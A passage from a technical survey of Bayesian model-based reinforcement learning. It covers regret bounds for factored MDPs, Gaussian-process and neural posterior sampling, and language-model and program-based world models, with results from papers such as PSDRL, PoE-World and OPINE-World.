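| Optimal policy | 3677 | 3677 | 3677 |

BEETLE, which Poupart and colleagues published in 2006, computes a plan for the whole space of beliefs. RAM-RMAX is an optimistic method that can exploit shared parameters.

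Without any sharing, BOSS, which merges several sampled models, lost reward equal to 18% of the optimum, and BEETLE lost 52%. An agent that returned to the start at every step would earn about 1,600, so BEETLE hardly learned to use the chain. Asmuth and colleagues attribute BEETLE's loss to planning, because the larger parameter space makes it hard to complete the analysis. An unstructured model thus requires more data and can also be too large for a planner that reasons about every parameter.

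In the middle column, the model has one slip probability per action, so trying one action no longer teaches the agent about the other. The agent that acts on the expected model loses 385 points, while BOSS and BEETLE, which explore, lose almost nothing. When the model shares no parameters, acting on the expected model does slightly better than BOSS, so exploring gains nothing on this problem.

### When the sharing assumption is wrong

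In the two-cluster chain, actions slip with probability 0.2 in states 1, 3 and 5 and with probability 0.7 in states 2 and 4. The best policy takes the forward action in the odd states and the return action in the even ones, where the return action usually slips and moves the agent forward. In the long run, this policy earns a reward of about 3,320 per 1,000 steps, compared with about 1,710 for taking the forward action everywhere.

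The best policy alternates between actions, but under any single slip probability the same action advances the agent best in every state. An agent whose prior allows only one value can therefore never learn that policy. This explains why the clustering prior, which groups states by their behaviour, did better in the experiment. Its lead over fully separate parameters was smaller than on the original chain because it now had to learn two groups from the same amount of data. The differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001).

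The marble maze shows how much a good assumption about structure can help on a larger problem. Each move in the 6×6 grid goes as intended 80% of the time and sideways otherwise, and its outcome depends on which of at most 16 local wall patterns applies. BOSS with the clustering prior and ten sampled models behaved almost optimally from nearly the start. RMAX, an optimistic method that treats each cell separately, needed 50 to 250 attempts to do as well. This difference can't be attributed to structure alone, because the methods also explore differently and Asmuth and colleagues did not run BOSS with separate parameters for each cell in the maze. The clustering prior also gave BOSS extra information in its list of possible outcomes.

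### Regret that grows with the number of parameters

Experiments on small problems can't show how lost reward and learning time grow with problem size when the model is unstructured. *Near-optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs* (Osband and Van Roy, 2014) starts from a general limit: any algorithm that has to work on all MDPs with $S$ states and $A$ actions will, on some of them, lose reward of order at least $\sqrt{SAT}$ over $T$ steps. It needs on the order of $SA$ steps to guarantee near-optimal behaviour. For thirty machines, $SA$ is 33 billion, which would take more than a thousand years at one action per second.

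A factored model escapes this limit because it excludes most MDPs. Osband and Van Roy proved that if the agent knows the graph and the rewards, PSRL, which follows the best policy for one sampled model at a time, has a Bayesian regret of at most the order of

$$\mathbb E[\Psi]\,\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sqrt{|X[Z_j]|\,|S_j|\,T}$$

up to logarithmic factors. $|X[Z_j]|$ is the number of rows in variable $j$'s table, $|S_j|$ is the number of values the variable can take, and $\Psi$ is the largest difference in value between two states under the optimal policy. The sum appears because the distance between two products of distributions is at most the sum of the distances between their factors. If the forecasts for two machines are each off by 0.04, the joint forecast is off by at most 0.08, so small errors in small tables add up instead of multiplying.

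If the operator already knows what reboots do, the sum divided by $\sqrt T$ is about 38 for the line with its true wiring, 453 for the complete-parent model and 1,024 for a flat table. The complete-parent model would therefore need 144 times as many steps as the true wiring to reach the same average loss, and a flat table would need about 740 times as many.

These ratios compare upper bounds, which may be loose to different degrees. *Factorized Spectral Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise warns that, in its own comparison of structured and unstructured models, a smaller bound for the structured class does not prove that the unstructured class needs more data. The constants are also large. Osband and Van Roy give an explicit version of their bound for a symmetric problem. With ten machines, three parents each and episodes of 20 steps, that bound exceeds the total available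 reward for tens of millions of steps.

### Tighter bounds and unknown graphs

Later work removed most of the slack. In the table, $n$ is the number of variables, each with at most $J$ rows and $W$ values, and $H$ is the episode length. The last column uses the line's values ($n=10$, $J=8$, $W=2$) and episodes of 20 steps ($H=20$). All three results assume the agent knows the graph.

| Result | Regret, without logarithms | Divided by $\sqrt T$, for the line |
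|---|---|---|
| Osband and Van Roy, 2014 | $nH\sqrt{WJT}$ | 800 |
| Tian and colleagues, 2020 | $n\sqrt{HJT}$ | 126 |
| *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs*, 2020 | $\sqrt{nHJT}$ | 40 |

The middle row comes from Tian, Qian and Sra's *Towards Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (2020), whose method gives rarely tried actions a bonus. It adds up a bonus for each variable and a further bonus for each pair of variables. Without the pair bonuses, it is hard to prove that the total covers the error. If the forecasts for two machines are off by $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, their product contains an extra error of $\delta_1\delta_2$ that neither machine's own bonus accounts for. The pair bonuses shrink quickly, so they hardly affect the total regret, but they guide exploration early on. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with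 Application to Constrained RL* (2020) gained another factor of $\sqrt n$ with a finer analysis of the variance.

Rosenberg and Mansour (2020), in *Oracle-Efficient Regret Minimization in Factored MDPs with Unknown Structure*, proved a lower bound that matches the last row, so that row gives the best possible rate for a known graph. The lower bound grows exponentially with the number of parents, because $J$ doubles with each one. In a truly dense network, no method can avoid this growth in the worst case. Simple graphs help only if they approximate the dynamics well, as they did early on in Ross and Pineau's dense network.

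Rosenberg and Mansour also gave the first regret guarantee for agents that do not know the graph. Their algorithm tests candidate parent sets by checking whether adding other variables changes the observed frequencies. Suppose machine 3 depends on itself and on machines 2 and 4, and the candidate set leaves out machine 4. When only machine 4 is down, machine 3 fails 13% of the time instead of 3%. Once the data show this difference clearly, the algorithm discards the candidate. Each test needs counts for the union of two parent sets, so with sets of three it can need up to 64 rows instead of 8. Regret still grows as $\sqrt T$ and does not depend directly on the number of joint states.

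For tasks without resets, Xu and Tewari (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs*, proved bounds for PSRL and for an optimistic algorithm. Both bounds depend on the diameter, which they show can be misleading for factored problems. Take two independent wheels with four positions each, where both wheels move one place forward or backward at every step. The sum of the positions stays either even or odd, so half of the joint states are unreachable from any start and the diameter is infinite. The problem is still easy because the agent can learn each wheel separately. Xu and Tewari propose a measure that accounts for this, but the algorithm that uses it needs a planner with no known efficient implementation.

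The other bounds also depend on a planner. A compact model does not generally have a compact value function, and finding the best policy for a factored MDP can take exponentially long. Gast, Gaujal and Khun (2021) study an exception in *Learning Algorithms for Markovian Bandits*, where the agent has $n$ options, each with its own state, and only the chosen option's state changes. The best policy computes a number for each option separately and picks the option with the highest number, so planning time grows linearly with $n$. With a prior that reflects this structure, PSRL's regret grows as $\sqrt n$, whereas bounds for a generic learner grow exponentially with $n$. The corresponding version of the optimistic algorithm UCRL2 has a similar regret bound but takes exponential time, because the most favourable combination of options is hard to find.

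### Starting from part of the graph

A designer often knows some of the dependencies between variables. C-PSRL, by Mutti and colleagues, takes a list of known parents for each variable and a limit $Z$ on the number of parents. Before each episode, it draws a parent set for every variable from those that fit the list and the limit. It then draws the probabilities for that graph and follows the best policy for the resulting model.

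Its Bayesian regret over $K$ episodes is of order

$$\Big(H^{5/2}N^{1+Z/2}d_Y+\sqrt{H\,2^{\,d_X-\eta}}\Big)\sqrt K,$$

where $d_X$ is the number of state and action variables, $d_Y$ the number of state variables, $N$ the number of values each can take, and $\eta$ the smallest number of parents that the designer has listed for any variable. The first term is the price of learning the probabilities and the second the price of learning the graph. Each extra known parent per variable reduces the second term by a factor of $\sqrt2$.

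Mutti and colleagues tested C-PSRL on randomly generated factored MDPs with $d_X=9$, $d_Y=6$, $Z=5$, $N=2$ and $H=100$, and listed two parents for each variable. Over 500 episodes, C-PSRL's regret was far below that of PSRL with a flat table and close to that of PSRL with the full graph. They also tested it on a taxi problem, in which a driver takes a passenger to a destination. On a 3×3 grid, both C-PSRL and flat PSRL found a good policy. On a 5×5 grid, C-PSRL had learned a good policy after 400 episodes, but flat PSRL's regret was still growing at a constant rate.

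The regret bound does not explain these results. With the settings of the random problems and constants omitted, its first term is about 6.8 million and its second about 113. Listing no parents would raise the second term to 226, a negligible change in the total. According to the bound, partial knowledge of the graph matters only when each variable has more than about forty unlisted candidate parents. In the experiments it helps with far fewer, and the proof is too loose to capture this benefit.

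The graphs that C-PSRL samples are also an unreliable guide to the real dependencies. If leaving out a true link always reduces the achievable reward, a graph picked at random from a long enough run contains all the true links with high probability, but it may also contain unnecessary ones. A designer who wants to know which machines are connected would have to test the links separately.

Mutti and colleagues leave wrong priors to future work. If variables are binary, a wrongly listed parent doubles the size of the variable's table, which slows learning but still lets the agent find the true model. Setting the limit $Z$ too low does more harm because it excludes the true graph, so the agent cannot learn it from any amount of data.

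### Structure that is only roughly right

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that real systems rarely split exactly into independent parts. To see how much error a missing dependency causes, suppose a machine's neighbour is down 10% of the time. The machine's failure probability is 0.033 when the neighbour is up and 0.13 when it is down. A model without the link predicts the average, 0.043, in both cases, which is 0.087 too low when the neighbour is down. A model with the link has to estimate the 0.13 from only the steps when the neighbour is down, and its typical error there falls below 0.087 after about 15 such steps, which takes about 150 steps in all. The model without the link forecasts better until then and worse from then on.

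*Overcoming the Curse of Dimensionality in Reinforcement Learning Through Approximate Factorization* (Lu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) accepts possible model error in exchange for needing fewer samples. Its method divides the variables into groups and learns a table that predicts each group's transitions from a chosen subset of the variables. If the true dynamics factor that way, the number of samples needed grows with the size of the largest table instead of with the number of state-action pairs. If they don't, the method still needs fewer samples but has an irreducible error that depends on the largest gap between the true dynamics and the best factored version. *Factorized Spectral Representations for Reinforcement Learning* finds the same kind of error for its own model class. Lu and colleagues assume that the agent can query any state and action at will, which an operator of a live network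 can't do.

A wrong structure is particularly dangerous for methods that guarantee a minimum performance. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2025), in *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs*, use the failing-computers problem as their standard example. From data they compute a range for each machine's failure probability, then find the policy that performs best under the worst probabilities in those ranges. With high confidence, the policy does at least that well on the real system. The guarantee is difficult to obtain partly because all the ranges have to be correct at once with that confidence. An unstructured model has more ranges, so each one has to be wider.

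This effect alone is modest. With 95% confidence overall and a standard concentration bound, the ranges for the complete-parent model of the line are 27% wider than those for the true wiring at equal numbers of observations. Most of the saving comes from each row collecting observations faster. Schnitzer and colleagues report that factored learning needs orders of magnitude less data than flat methods. But the guarantee holds only if the factors are independent. If two machines' failures are correlated, the true dynamics lie outside the set of models considered in the worst case.

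Errors in the prior distort exploration as well. *Priors Matter* (2025), a study of Bayesian deep Q-learning, notes that Thompson sampling explores too much if the posterior narrows too slowly and too little if it narrows too fast. If the graph is missing a link, the posterior narrows too fast because it pools observations that belong in different rows. Despite these risks, recent methods often assume the graph is known. *Neural Bayesian Networks for Modular and Scalable Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2026), for example, assumes the designer supplies it and leaves structure learning to future work.

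### Checking a structured model against an unstructured one

A designer can choose between model classes by comparing their held-out likelihood, error on visited states, and return, but none of these measures is enough alone.

Held-out likelihood can be computed without knowing the true dynamics. For example, the designer can fit each candidate model to the first 1,000 steps, then sum the log probabilities it assigns to the next 500 transitions. All candidates must be scored on the same transitions, because agents with different models visit different states. Only the difference between models is informative, since even a perfect model's likelihood keeps falling as transitions are added. If a missing link matters in 10% of the steps, a model without it should lose an average of about 0.085 nats on each of those 50 steps, or 4.25 nats in total, which corresponds to odds of about 70 to 1 against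 it. The designer should also look at individual steps, since an overconfident model can lose more than that on a single unexpected transition.

Error on visited states is Ross and Pineau's distance with each state weighted by how often the agent visited it. Goo and Hong's proof supports this weighting, because errors in states the agent never visits add nothing to PSRL's regret. In a simulator, the designer can compute the error directly. On a real network, the designer can group steps by forecast failure probability and check whether machines with a 10% forecast fail about 10% of the time.

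Neither check can detect a bad policy. An operator who never reboots anything ends up with ten failed machines and perfect forecasts, because nothing ever changes. A bad policy does show up in the return, which is easier to interpret if the designer also runs the same search with the true model in a simulator. The difference in return between that run and the optimal policy is due to the planner, and the difference between that run and the learning agent is due to the model.

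| Held-out likelihood | Error on visited states | Return | Probable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Low | The search is too shallow or takes too few samples |
| Low | Low | High or low | Machines fail together, and the model treats them as independent |
| Low | High | High | The errors do not change which action is best |
| Low | High | Low | Too little data for the model class, or a wrong structure |

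To tell which of the two causes in the last row applies, the designer can fit the model to half of the data and then to all of it. If the error on visited states falls by about 30%, the model mainly lacks data, and a sparser graph or shared parameters may help. If the error hardly changes, the structure is probably wrong and more data will not correct it.

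## Neural networks, language models and programs as the learned model

Flat tables, parent graphs and clusters all store the agent's knowledge as counts over a list of possible outcomes. Camera images, joint angles and paragraphs of text almost never repeat exactly, so nearly every count would stay at zero or one. Bayes' rule still defines a posterior over models of such environments, but when the model is a neural network with millions of weights, nobody can write that posterior down or sample from it exactly.

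Osband and colleagues pointed out that PSRL needs only one sampled model per episode, rather than the full posterior distribution, because it follows the best policy for that model. They added that an approximate sampler such as Metropolis-Hastings can draw the sample when the distribution has no formula. Researchers have since used a random function, the last layer of a neural network, one of several separately trained networks, and a hypothesis written in English as the sample. Other systems write the model as a computer program and mostly give up sampling. The accuracy of the approximation matters because the regret proof for PSRL assumes that the sampled model and the true one have the same distribution given the data.

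### Continuous control with Gaussian processes

For quantities such as positions and speeds, there is still a model class with an exact posterior. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, in which a kernel $c(x,y)$ sets how strongly the function's values at inputs $x$ and $y$ are related. Suppose the agent has seen one output $y_1$ at input $x_1$, with noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Its belief about the function's value at another input $x$ is then a normal distribution with

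$$\text{mean}=\frac{c(x,x_1)\,y_1}{c(x_1,x_1)+\sigma^2},\qquad \text{variance}=c(x,x)-\frac{c(x,x_1)^2}{c(x_1,x_1)+\sigma^2}.$$

With more observations, matrices replace the single numbers. If the kernel is $e^{-\text{distance}^2/2}$, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the observed output is 0.5, the agent believes the following:

| Distance from the observed input | Expected value | Standard deviation |
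|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

With a Gaussian process, the agent can learn about nearby inputs from a single observation, which is not possible with a flat table. In the Gaussian-process version of PSRL, the agent keeps a separate process for each component of the next state. At the start of each episode, it samples a function from each process and follows the best policy for the sampled dynamics.

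In March 2026, *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control* proved that this method's Bayesian regret over $T$ steps is at most of order

$$H\sqrt{(d_s+d_a)\,\gamma_T\,T\ln T},$$

where $H$ is the episode length and $d_s$ and $d_a$ are the numbers of state and action variables. The quantity $\gamma_T$ is the expected information gain, which measures how much the visited inputs reveal about the dynamics. With the numbers above, the first observation is worth $\tfrac12\ln(1+1/0.01)=2.3$ nats. A second one at the same input adds only 0.34, but one at a distant input adds another 2.3.

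If the agent could keep reaching distant, unfamiliar states, $\gamma_T$ would grow in proportion to $T$ and the bound would be useless. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so the states have no fixed limit. The proof therefore first shows that, with probability at least $1-2/T$, every visited state lies in a ball whose radius grows only like $\sqrt{\ln T}$. It does this step by step through the episode. If the current state lies in some ball, then with high probability a random function's largest value on that ball is limited, so the next state falls in a ball that is not much larger. Many earlier analyses assumed bounded states, which contradicts Gaussian noise. A 2021 proof by Fan and Ming treated the true function's value at a visited state as normally distributed, even though the states an agent visits depend on that same function.

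How fast the regret grows depends on how smooth the dynamics are. The 2026 paper tested this on a navigation task with two state variables and two action variables, using 100 episodes of 20 steps and 20 random seeds. The measured growth was close to the predicted rates, and smoother kernels gave lower regret. Matérn kernels, which also appear below, produce rougher functions the smaller their parameter:

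| Kernel | Predicted growth of regret | Steps needed to halve the average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential | $T^{1/2}$ | 4 times as many |
| Matérn 5/2 | $T^{13/18}$ | 12 times as many |
| Matérn 3/2 | $T^{11/14}$ | 25 times as many |
| Matérn 1/2 | $T^{9/10}$ | 1,000 times as many |

The theorem assumes that the agent knows the reward function and the size of the noise, that rewards and actions are bounded, and that the true dynamics are a random draw from the agent's prior. That prior has mean zero and a bounded kernel, so the agent initially expects the next state to be near the origin, however far away the current state is. Except over a limited range, this poorly describes a vehicle whose next position is its current position plus a displacement. The theorem does not cover linear kernels, which would suit such a system better. It also requires exact sampling and perfect planning,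 which the experiments could only approximate.

### Sampling the last layer of a neural network

A kernel has to specify in advance which inputs are alike, and this is hard to do for images. A neural network can learn it. Sasso, Conserva and Rauber (2023), in *Posterior Sampling for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combined a learned representation with an exact posterior over a small part of the network. Their agent, PSDRL, repeats these steps at regular intervals while it plays:

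1. Train a network that compresses each screen into a short vector, and another that predicts the next vector and the reward from the current vector, the action and a memory of earlier steps.
2. Treat every layer of the prediction network except the last as fixed. The prediction is then a linear function of the features that those layers compute, so Bayesian linear regression gives an exact normal posterior over the last layer's weights.
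3. Draw one set of last-layer weights, which completes one sampled model.
4. Train a value network on that model for a short time, then choose the actions that look best one step ahead in the model.

For a single feature with values $\phi_1,\phi_2,\dots$ in the data, step 2 gives the weight a posterior variance of $1/(1/\sigma_0^2+\sum_i\phi_i^2/\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma_0^2$ is the prior variance and $\sigma^2$ the assumed noise. The variance shrinks every time the feature is active, much as a Dirichlet posterior narrows when its counts grow. But the posterior leaves out uncertainty about the features themselves. If the network gives a new kind of enemy the same features as a familiar one, the agent will be as confident in its predictions about the new enemy as about the familiar one.

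PSRL would solve each sampled model from scratch. Sasso and colleagues found that this slowed learning, even when they trained each new value network for four times as many iterations, which raised total computation by about 60%. PSDRL therefore keeps its value network from one sample to the next. The old plan could then persist regardless of the new sample, so the agent chooses its actions by looking one step ahead in the current sampled model.

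They tested PSDRL on 55 Atari games with one million steps per game and three random seeds. DreamerV2, a strong neural agent of the time, also learns a model but does not sample from a posterior. The other two methods sample value functions instead of models. A score of 0% is random play, and 100% is a professional player for the first two rows and the human world record for the last:

| Measure over 55 games | PSDRL | DreamerV2 | Bootstrapped DQN | Successor Uncertainties |
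|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median, against a professional | 23% | 18% | 7% | 0% |
| Mean, against a professional | 58% | 100% | 0% | 21% |
| Mean, against the record | 6% | 8% | 0% | 0% |

PSDRL clearly beat the agents that sample value functions, but against DreamerV2 the result depends on the measure, since a few games with very high scores can dominate the mean and the median ignores how well an agent does on its best games. To isolate the effect of sampling, Sasso and colleagues kept the same networks but replaced the sampled model with random exploratory actions. In Freeway, where rewards are rare, PSDRL quickly learned the best policy. With random actions, the agent learned much more slowly when it explored a lot and settled on a worse policy when it explored little.

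PSDRL assumes deterministic environments. It also has to recompute its posterior from stored transitions whenever the features change, so it loses any experience that no longer fits in its memory buffer. Games with very rare rewards would need a larger buffer and longer planning.

### Tree search over networks learned from fixed data

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent must find a good policy from a fixed set of recorded transitions, without exploring. Many models fit such data equally well but make different predictions where the data are sparse. In *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) train several neural networks on the same data from different random starting weights and treat this ensemble as a set of samples from the posterior. The networks' predictions aren't guaranteed to differ by as much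 as Bayes' rule requires, since all the networks may make the same mistake.

The networks start with equal weights, and after each transition the agent reweights them exactly as Ross and Pineau reweighted their sampled wirings.

Searching over these beliefs needs a different kind of tree from the discrete case because, when states are continuous, every simulated next state is new and the search would never return to a node to average over it. Chen and colleagues limit the branching so that a node visited $N$ times gets about $N^\beta$ next states, with $\beta$ between 0 and 1. At $\beta=0.5$, a hundred visits produce about ten next states, and further simulations reuse the least-visited of these.

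This reuse breaks root sampling, which keeps one sampled model for a whole simulation and relies on models reaching each node in proportion to their posterior probabilities. In the earlier example of two models and an alarm, 90% of the simulations that reach the alarm node should use the first model. But if the search sends simulations there because the node has few visits, whether or not the sampled model produced an alarm, both models arrive equally often and the first model's share drifts from 90% towards 50%. Chen and colleagues therefore update the weights explicitly at every step inside the tree, which takes little computation with a small ensemble. They prove that the estimated value at the root converges to the best value for the ensemble, up to an error from cutting off the search.

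An offline agent can't collect new data to correct a mistaken belief, so Chen and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward in proportion to how much the networks' estimates of an action's value differ. Kolter and Ng's exploration bonus, by contrast, favours uncertain actions. Chen and colleagues then train a policy network to reproduce the results of the search, so the finished agent doesn't have to search when it acts.

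On twelve standard simulated robot data sets, the method averaged 80.3 on a scale where about 100 is expert performance, against 76.5 for MOBILE, the best of the offline methods in the comparison. Reweighting the networks reduced overall prediction error on ten of the twelve data sets. The test on a simulated tokamak, a type of nuclear fusion reactor, separates the contributions of reweighting and search. The scores are average returns, and values nearer zero are better:

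| Method | Average return over three tracking tasks |
|---|---|
| Ensemble with equal weights | −71.0 |
| The same with reweighting | −28.0 |
| The same with reweighting and tree search | −20.6 |

Most of the improvement came from the beliefs and a smaller part from the search. Each figure comes from three random seeds, and the standard deviations on single tasks reached 12, so the search's contribution is uncertain. The simulator was itself a neural network trained on data from a real reactor. *VariBASed* (2026) continues this line of work without a search tree.

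### Language models that carry out PSRL

When states and actions are text, even a neural model of the dynamics is hard to define. Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, keep the PSRL algorithm but use a language model for each of its steps, and they don't instruct any of the models to explore. The designer writes the prior as a description in English. Before each episode, one language model reads the current description and writes a specific hypothesis about how the environment works. A second chooses actions that would be best if the hypothesis were true. After the episode, a third rewrites the description to reflect what happened.

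This is convenient in Wordle, where the player has six attempts to find a hidden five-letter word and learns after each guess whether each letter is correct, misplaced or absent. The full transition model is enormous, but it depends only on the hidden word, so the agent's hypothesis can be a single word and its written beliefs can be a list of letters and positions.

Arumugam and Griffiths compared their agent with three others built from language models. Reflexion writes advice to itself after each episode, a second agent learns from examples of its past episodes, and a third uses language models for a classic algorithm called policy iteration. Most agents used OpenAI's GPT-4o:

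| Task | Result for PSRL with language models |
|---|---|
| Five options, one paying off 60% of the time and the rest 40%; 100 choices | Lower regret than exact Thompson sampling at one setting |
| Customer service, finding the cause of a complaint in 20 turns | No other agent significantly better; far ahead once the prior included the true cause |
| Lock with 3 different digits, 720 possible codes, 8 attempts | Lowest regret of the four agents |
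| Wordle | Lowest regret of the four agents |
| RiverSwim with 3 states | GPT-4o failed; o1-mini matched ordinary PSRL |
| RiverSwim with 4 states | o1-mini failed |

Failure in RiverSwim means that regret kept growing at a nearly constant rate. In Wordle, the best rival agent was not significantly better than PSRL running on GPT-4o, even when the rival used a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. The customer service comparison slightly favors the method, because the improved prior included the correct answer among its candidates and the rival agents did not receive that list.

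Most of these experiments used 20 to 40 trials. The evidence for an advantage over exact Thompson sampling in the first task is weak, since it comes from 20 trials of 100 choices and the advantage appeared at only one of four settings.

When a language model samples hypotheses from written beliefs, their spread depends partly on the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is. In an exact method, the spread follows from the counts of successes and failures alone. When Arumugam and Griffiths described the prior as a Beta(1, 1) distribution, the updating model kept these counts correctly. But at temperatures of 1 or below, the sampling model usually wrote hypotheses that favoured whichever option had succeeded most often, so the agent stuck with early winners, as an agent that acts on its best estimate would. Raising the temperature to 1.2 restored behaviour similar to Thompson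 sampling.

In RiverSwim, both belief updating and planning failed. Some updates dropped a transition the agent had already learned, which could stop all further progress. Samples also kept assigning noticeable probability to transitions that never happen. By comparison, with four possible next states and starting counts of 0.1, ten visits with the same outcome under exact updating leave the other three states a combined expected probability of only $0.3/10.4$, or about 3%. Even with an accurate hypothesis, the acting model often chose the small nearby reward over the long swim to the larger one.

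A designer can check a written posterior on a problem small enough to solve exactly. If a machine has survived 30 times and failed twice, a hundred sampled hypotheses should give failure probabilities with a mean near 0.063 and a standard deviation near 0.042. A much smaller spread means too little exploration. The planning failures may no longer occur, because GPT-4o, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 date from 2024 and early 2025 and current models are far more capable. But a better planner would not correct the spread of the samples.

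Some failures come from PSRL itself rather than from the language models. Arumugam and Griffiths set up a choice between eleven options. One of the first ten gives a reward of 1 and the other nine give nothing. The eleventh gives a reward below 1 that reveals which of the ten is best. A sensible agent would try the eleventh option first, but PSRL never does because that option isn't the best choice under any hypothesis. A variant that weighed expected loss against information gained found the right strategy in all ten trials.

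### Programs as models of the world

A program can describe dynamics much more compactly than a table. A few lines of code can state the rules for failures and reboots in the computer network. It is difficult to find the right program among all possible ones. Recent systems show a language model some recorded transitions and ask it to propose programs. WorldCoder, from 2024, has the language model write one program for the whole environment and repair it when a prediction fails.

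Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, instead collect hundreds of short programs, which they call experts. One might encode that touching a skull kills the player, another that pressing left on a platform moves the player left. Each expert gives a probability distribution over the next value of some object's position, speed or visibility. It is uniform for anything that the program does not mention. The model multiplies them together:

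$$p(o'\mid \text{history})\propto\prod_i p_i(o'\mid\text{history})^{\theta_i},$$

where $o'$ is the next observation and $\theta_i$ is the weight of expert $i$. Suppose a player's speed can be −2, 0 or 2. One expert gives these values probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 because the player pressed left. Another gives 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 because a wall is in the way. With weights of 1 and 2, the combined probability of standing still is 0.88. A weighted average would give only 0.57. Multiplying lets a rule with a high weight override the others, as a wall should.

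PoE-World chooses the single set of these weights that makes the recorded data most likely, rather than computing a posterior over them, and discards experts with low weights. Its forecasts are probabilistic, but it does not represent which other sets of rules would fit the data almost as well. To plan, the agent searches for a sequence of actions that scores well in the model, guided by a higher-level plan about which objects the player should touch. The model also includes learned constraints that rule out physically impossible scenes. The planner reached its goal in Montezuma's Revenge in five of nine attempts with these constraints and two of nine without them, although prediction accuracy barely changed.

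*One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad et al., 2025) applies a similar idea to Crafter, a survival game with random events, many kinds of objects and enemies that can kill the player. Its system, OneLife, learns from a single episode without rewards. Each rule is a Python class with a condition and an effect, and a rule whose condition fails makes no prediction. Each transition therefore affects only the weights of the rules that applied to it, so a zombie's movement doesn't change the weight of a crafting rule. Like PoE-World, OneLife keeps one fitted set of weights. Both also assume that each attribute changes independently given the past, so neither could represent two computers failing together because of a shared power supply.

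To test planning with OneLife, Khan and colleagues wrote two plans for each of three situations and ran both inside the learned model. In one situation, the plans were to make a sword before fighting zombies or to fight at once. The model ranked the plans correctly in all three situations. This was a modest test, because the model did not have to find a plan itself and guessing would get all three right one time in eight.

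Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026), in *OPINE-World*, a paper from late 2026, use one program again but add explicit beliefs about what the agent has not yet understood. The program is deterministic and must reproduce every recorded transition. When a prediction fails, a language model rewrites it. Beside the program, the system keeps notes in English on unresolved ideas and a table of counts for each combination of object type, action and context. A group of $n$ observations, in which the most common effect occurred $m$ times, gets an exploration priority of

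$$1-\frac{m}{1+n}.$$

An untested combination has priority 1. After nine identical results the priority is 0.1, and after ten results split evenly between two effects it is 0.55. Because the games are deterministic, split results mean that the effect depends on a variable the system has not yet distinguished, and a language model then looks for it. The counts are smoothed like a Dirichlet posterior with equal starting counts, but they only direct exploration, and the agent never samples a program from them. It plans by running the current program forward until some action sequence reaches the goal. If the real game deviates from the plan, the agent has found a program error that matters for reaching the goal.

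Courtis and colleagues tested OPINE-World on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, a 2026 benchmark in which an agent sees only pixels and has to discover both the rules and the goal. The score compares the agent's number of actions with that of humans:

| System | Language model | Score | Games completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | |
| Language model alone | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | |
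| OPINE-World | GPT-5.5 | 84.3% | 21 of 25 |
| OPINE-World | Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.4% | 20 of 25 |
| OPINE-World without the counts | Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.2% | 12 of 25 |
| Best competing system | GPT-5.5 | 63.7% | 14 of 25 |

Removing the counts lowered the score by 20 points. In nine games where the two versions completed different numbers of levels, the full system discovered 920 distinct effects and the version without counts discovered 449. Both wrote correct rules for nearly everything they saw, so the difference came from the actions they tried. Random exploration did not help in the same way and often disrupted a good plan. This is good evidence that even an agent with an exact program benefits from tracking its uncertainty. The system's lead over others is less certain, because the comparison left out methods that rely on much stronger language models and methods that treat the model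 as a black box.

### Programs against neural networks

The comparison that would settle whether programs or neural networks make better models is missing from all three papers. None of them tests its programs against a neural network that learns the dynamics from the same data. The closest is PoE-World's contest with PPO, a standard neural method that learns a policy directly and builds no model. In Pong, the score is the difference in points when one side reaches 21. In Montezuma's Revenge, 100 points means that the player has collected the first key. Each game also has an altered version, with three balls and three opponents in Pong and a rearranged level in Montezuma's Revenge:

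| Agent | Steps in the environment | Pong | Pong, altered | Montezuma's Revenge | Montezuma's Revenge, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoE-World | Up to 3,000 | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| WorldCoder | Up to 3,000 | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Language model choosing actions directly | | −20.0 | −20.7 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO | 100,000 | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO | 20 million | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

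PoE-World and WorldCoder also received a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames for each original game. With little data, PoE-World was clearly ahead, although it still lost at Pong by about 21 points to 9. PPO overtook it after more than a million steps and eventually won easily. On Montezuma's Revenge, PPO never scored, because an agent that explores at random almost never reaches the key.

The prediction results compare programs only with other programs. On randomly chosen frames of Montezuma's Revenge, PoE-World predicted 76% of the moving objects' attributes correctly and WorldCoder 58%. PoE-World got the entire next observation right 31% of the time, and WorldCoder 10%. In Crafter, Khan and colleagues tested how often each model ranked the true next state first among 7 to 11 candidates, where guessing would succeed roughly 9% to 14% of the time. OneLife did so 18.7% of the time. Fitting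 the same rules with PoE-World's method gave 10.8%. OneLife's accuracy was higher but still low, and fitting the weights did not make the generated states any closer to the true ones than leaving the weights out.

PoE-World's data efficiency comes from the language model's prior knowledge as well as from its use of code. The language model was trained on text about Atari games, which probably taught it that skulls are dangerous and ladders are for climbing, whereas PPO starts without this knowledge. In Bayesian terms, the language model has a strong prior that happens to fit these games. Prior knowledge isn't enough by itself, since the direct-choice agent in the table had the same kind of knowledge but no learned model, and it scored no better than random play. But this comparison doesn't show how many of the rules the language model inferred from the data and how many came from its training.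 The altered levels don't show this either, because they rearrange objects whose rules stay the same.

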